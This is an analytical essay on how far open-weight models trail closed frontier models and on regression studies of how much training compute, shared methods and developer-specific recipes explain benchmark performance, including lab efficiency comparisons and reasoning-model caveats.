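Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, so studies of open models give a good idea of how far China is behind. In the most recent study, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, to the day the open model's weights became public.

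When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind by this measure, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the release is dated to October 23, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service, the lag at release was 52 days.

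Other measures give longer lags. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind on the ECI since January 2026. Even for a single model, the lag can vary widely with the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, about half its lag on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's count but 34 days behind on the ECI.

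A more serious problem is that developers may tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. If that difference still holds, the true gap to the best closed models may be closer to 6 months than to 3. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which could make the gap larger.

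Compute doesn't explain the order among open models either. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but Raschka put its Ergo, the best American open model in December, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

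## Statistical studies of compute and performance across many models

Studies of hundreds of models find that more training compute normally brings higher scores. There are exceptions, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which matched Grok 3 with about a hundredth of the training compute. Most of the evidence for the general pattern comes from comparing models whose compute differs by factors of hundreds or thousands, and the compute gaps between leading labs are much smaller.

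### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers owe their results to compute or to private methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

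Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.39 for a score of 80%. Log-odds suit exam scores because the same increase in log-odds raises a score near 50% much more than a score near 100%.

On the right side, β₀ is a constant and C is training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. The slope β is the gain from ten times the compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods a model came out in and captures improvements in method shared across the field. The term ν, the "secret sauce", depends on the developer and captures whatever that company does consistently better or worse than others, such as preparing data or fine-tuning. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

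The slope was 0.789. Dividing any of the last three terms by the slope and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.692, which converts to 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2025 therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to reach the same score.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds, the developer 14%, and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Mertens and colleagues put the developer's share at 14 to 18% in their summary, but it reaches 34% in one of the samples they split by model size.

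Efficiency also varies widely within a company. After controlling for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. Differences between developers are of a similar size. Microsoft's models matched small developers' models that used 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from other models' compute. Its Phi models learned largely from synthetic data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that compute counts usually omit the larger model that often generates such data.

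### What explains the frontier

The best-known result is Mertens and colleagues' estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the top of the range. They compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while training compute rose about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
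|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

By this count, extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement. Compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88% between the two periods.

Those percentages can be reproduced by starting from a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, which by the study's formula would do hardly better than guessing. The 88% is therefore compute's share of the total improvement from guessing to GPT-4.5's score. It does not measure how much of the gap between GPT-4.5 and its rivals is due to compute. From a starting point of 10^26 FLOP, the same coefficients attribute about 55% of the remaining improvement to compute.

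### How the study got closed models' compute

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish few parameter and token counts, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 times the central estimate that Epoch AI's chip counts and dates imply. With the lower estimate, the top models' compute would have grown about 250-fold instead of 5,000-fold. At the same slope, compute would then contribute 1.9 of the 2.5 points of log-odds and still be the largest factor. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency, the −1.3 in the table, would also disappear.

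Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and again found that compute dominated. DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and the growth in top models' compute fell to about 80-fold. But this test appears to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute. The study lists the model at 10^25.8 FLOP, which under the 6ND rule implies about 700 billion parameters for 14.8 trillion training tokens. That is close to the model's total, but only 37 billion parameters are active for any token.

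Counting active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only about four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.789, that adds 0.5 to the log-odds, while the two scores differ by 1.8, so compute would explain about a quarter of the improvement. A proper correction would require refitting the whole regression, since other mixture-of-experts models may have the same error. Until someone does that, the claim that compute dominates at the frontier depends heavily on uncertain figures for a few large models.

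The other robustness tests went well, but they mostly check the equation, not the compute data. Different curve shapes and finer time periods hardly changed the results, and the slope didn't differ significantly between periods. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was a little lower, at 73 to 75%, and the spread between a developer's more and less efficient models was 186-fold.

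The slope seems to fall as models get larger. Among major developers' models, it is 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. This may reflect diminishing returns, but overestimating the compute of the largest models would also flatten the slope. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because 770 of its 809 models are built on only 211 base models.

### The five labs in the regression

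The study's coefficients also allow a comparison of the five labs with the most compute. The table shows how much each lab gets from a unit of training compute, with Meta set at 1.

| Developer | Estimated from all 809 models | Estimated from major developers' 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 18 |
| Google | 1.3 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |

The labs rank in the same order in both samples. Meta's last place is consistent with its tendency to rank lower in models than in compute, even though the data ends before Llama 4. xAI's first place is more surprising, because the company has a reputation for relying on large amounts of compute.

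I don't trust the sizes of these gaps, which differ almost twentyfold between the columns. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are on the list of major developers by exception, evidently because the data includes no more than three models from each. But even the smaller estimates span a factor of 2.8, the same as the labs' fleets at the end of 2025, so differences in method could plausibly cancel a lead in compute.

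### When labs choose their compute

A regression can also overstate the effect of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If a lab saves its largest runs for its best algorithms, its large models score higher partly because of those algorithms, but the regression attributes the whole gain to compute. The developer term in the "secret sauce" study removes lasting differences between companies, but not differences between one company's good and bad algorithms. If a lab instead used a very large run to make up for a weak algorithm, the regression would understate the effect of compute.

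One way around this is to compare models that share a training recipe. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes. It related training compute to the length of task a model can complete, which was mostly inferred from benchmark scores. After accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, compute explained 91% of the remaining variation, with the same slope fitted to both families. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to parameters varied with model size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

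The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some leveling off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive. Still, the fit is much tighter than across competing companies, which suggests that much of the scatter in the larger study comes from differences in recipe.

They also modeled better algorithms as the result of compute used for experiments. If that is right, capability grows in proportion to the growth of a lab's total research and development compute, which is close to the fleet claim. But they assumed the link between experiments and algorithms, and their test with the two families covers only training compute.

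Ho and colleagues used three generations of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with training compute, on the scale that became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Converted to ECI points, their slope is about 9 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A 2.8-fold lead corresponds to about 4 points, or between 3 and 5 depending on the generation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If both labs devoted the same share of their fleets to training a model, that lead would correspond to only 1.5 points, a gap so small that two current models would be effectively tied.

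Better methods can quickly make up for a gap in compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year. At that rate, methods seven months newer would offset a 2.8-fold compute lead. Their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the slopes differ so much across the three Llama generations.

### From a 5,000-fold range to a threefold one

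Compute can therefore drive progress over several years and still be a poor guide to which lab is ahead. By the "secret sauce" study's figures, top models' compute grew 5,000-fold over the period it covered. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the largest of the five fleets at the end of 2025 was only 2.8 times the size of the smallest.

Doubling the training compute of a model that scores 80% would raise its score to about 83.5%. Its log-odds start at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and doubling adds 0.789 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.238, for a total of 1.624. A small lead in compute gives a real gain, but a good or bad training recipe can easily change the score more.

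The 41-fold spread shows how much more. If efficiency follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is then log₁₀ 41 / 2.56 = 0.63, or about a factor of four in compute. The difference between two models varies more than either one alone, with a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. A 2.8-fold lead is log₁₀ 2.8 = 0.45, so the chance that the model with more compute scores higher is

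Φ(0.45 / 0.89) = Φ(0.50) ≈ 69%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table repeats the two calculations for other leads.

| Compute lead | Example | A score of 80% becomes | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | OpenAI's fleet over DeepMind's | 80.5% | 52% |
| 1.5-fold | OpenAI's fleet over Anthropic's | 82.1% | 58% |
| 2-fold | | 83.5% | 63% |
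| 2.8-fold | OpenAI's fleet over xAI's | 85.1% | 69% |
| 10-fold | | 89.8% | 87% |
| 100-fold | | 95.1% | 99% |
| 5,000-fold | GPT-4.5 over Llama 2 70B, by the study's figures | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |

These probabilities depend on four assumptions: both models come out in the same period, the two labs are equally efficient on average, each lab's training compute is proportional to its fleet, and the errors are independent. Proportionality is the weakest assumption, because labs divide their fleets differently.

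The 69% chance may be too low for flagship models. The 41-fold spread comes from all the major developers' models, including small and specialized ones, whereas a lab can try many recipes and use the best one for its flagship. Errors in the compute figures also show up as differences in efficiency, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is off by a factor of 18. The study also used a single exam, and an index built from many benchmarks should be less noisy. If the true spread is 6.4-fold, half as wide on a logarithmic scale, the chance rises to 84%. But if the noise in scores stays the same and the slope is the 0.47 found for large models, it falls to 62%.

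For the five fleets at the end of 2025, the same method predicts an average rank correlation of about 0.24 with the 41-fold spread and 0.45 with the 6.4-fold spread. The observed correlations at the four main dates are higher, at 0.6 to 0.9. The difference could be due to chance, since there are only five labs. It could also arise because flagship models are more consistent than the study's sample, or because good models bring in the money for larger fleets. Even if compute affects performance exactly as the regression estimates, the two rankings should match only loosely.

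### Other benchmarks

Epoch AI found a similar relationship on other benchmarks. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP, so a 2.8-fold lead corresponds to about 5 points. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models score barely above chance. MATH Level 5 scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but with much more scatter. On both benchmarks, newer models outscore older ones trained with equal compute. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the top models, including o1, so the trends are least informative about the range where the leading labs compete.

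A lab wants the best result its compute allows, so the average model may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. It uses about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

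The limit was fitted to one period's models and checked against the next period's to test whether it lasts. It held up well on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, the limit kept rising as developers found ways to get more from the same pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute often score lower than smaller ones from other families, while the best post-trained scores rise much more steadily with compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to a lab's potential than to the performance of any particular model. Llama 4 and Gemini 3.5 Pro show that a lab with plenty of chips can fall well short of that potential.

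### Reasoning models

The "secret sauce" study excludes reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. This is a serious gap for the period since September 2024, when reasoning models became dominant at the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, including o1, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, included reasoning models and used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure how the minimum training compute needed to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. At those rates, a 2.8-fold compute lead is equivalent to between three and four and a half months of this decline.

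The estimates for different score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which makes any single number doubtful. A commenter attributed the spread to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which he thought had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher excluded those two models, he still got a median of 16-fold, but the weighted average fell to 44-fold. His figures measure how fast other developers catch up with a known result, partly by learning from stronger models' answers. Progress at the frontier could be slower.

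Training compute can be a poor predictor of rank among the top models. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are an example. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, yet it came out only a month later and performed at least as well. In the calculation above, a model with five times the compute of another is outperformed about 22% of the time, so this result is unusual but not extraordinary.

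Pretraining compute still matters for reasoning models, at least in small experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores after reinforcement learning, however long that training continued. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for those with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the exact shares may not apply to them.

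A regression that covered reasoning models would also need a term for inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested how scores change as models get more tokens. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. Newer models generally gained faster from extra tokens, so a test with a low token limit can hide much of their advantage. Without data on inference, a regression would attribute to the developer's methods gains that any lab could partly match by paying for more tokens.
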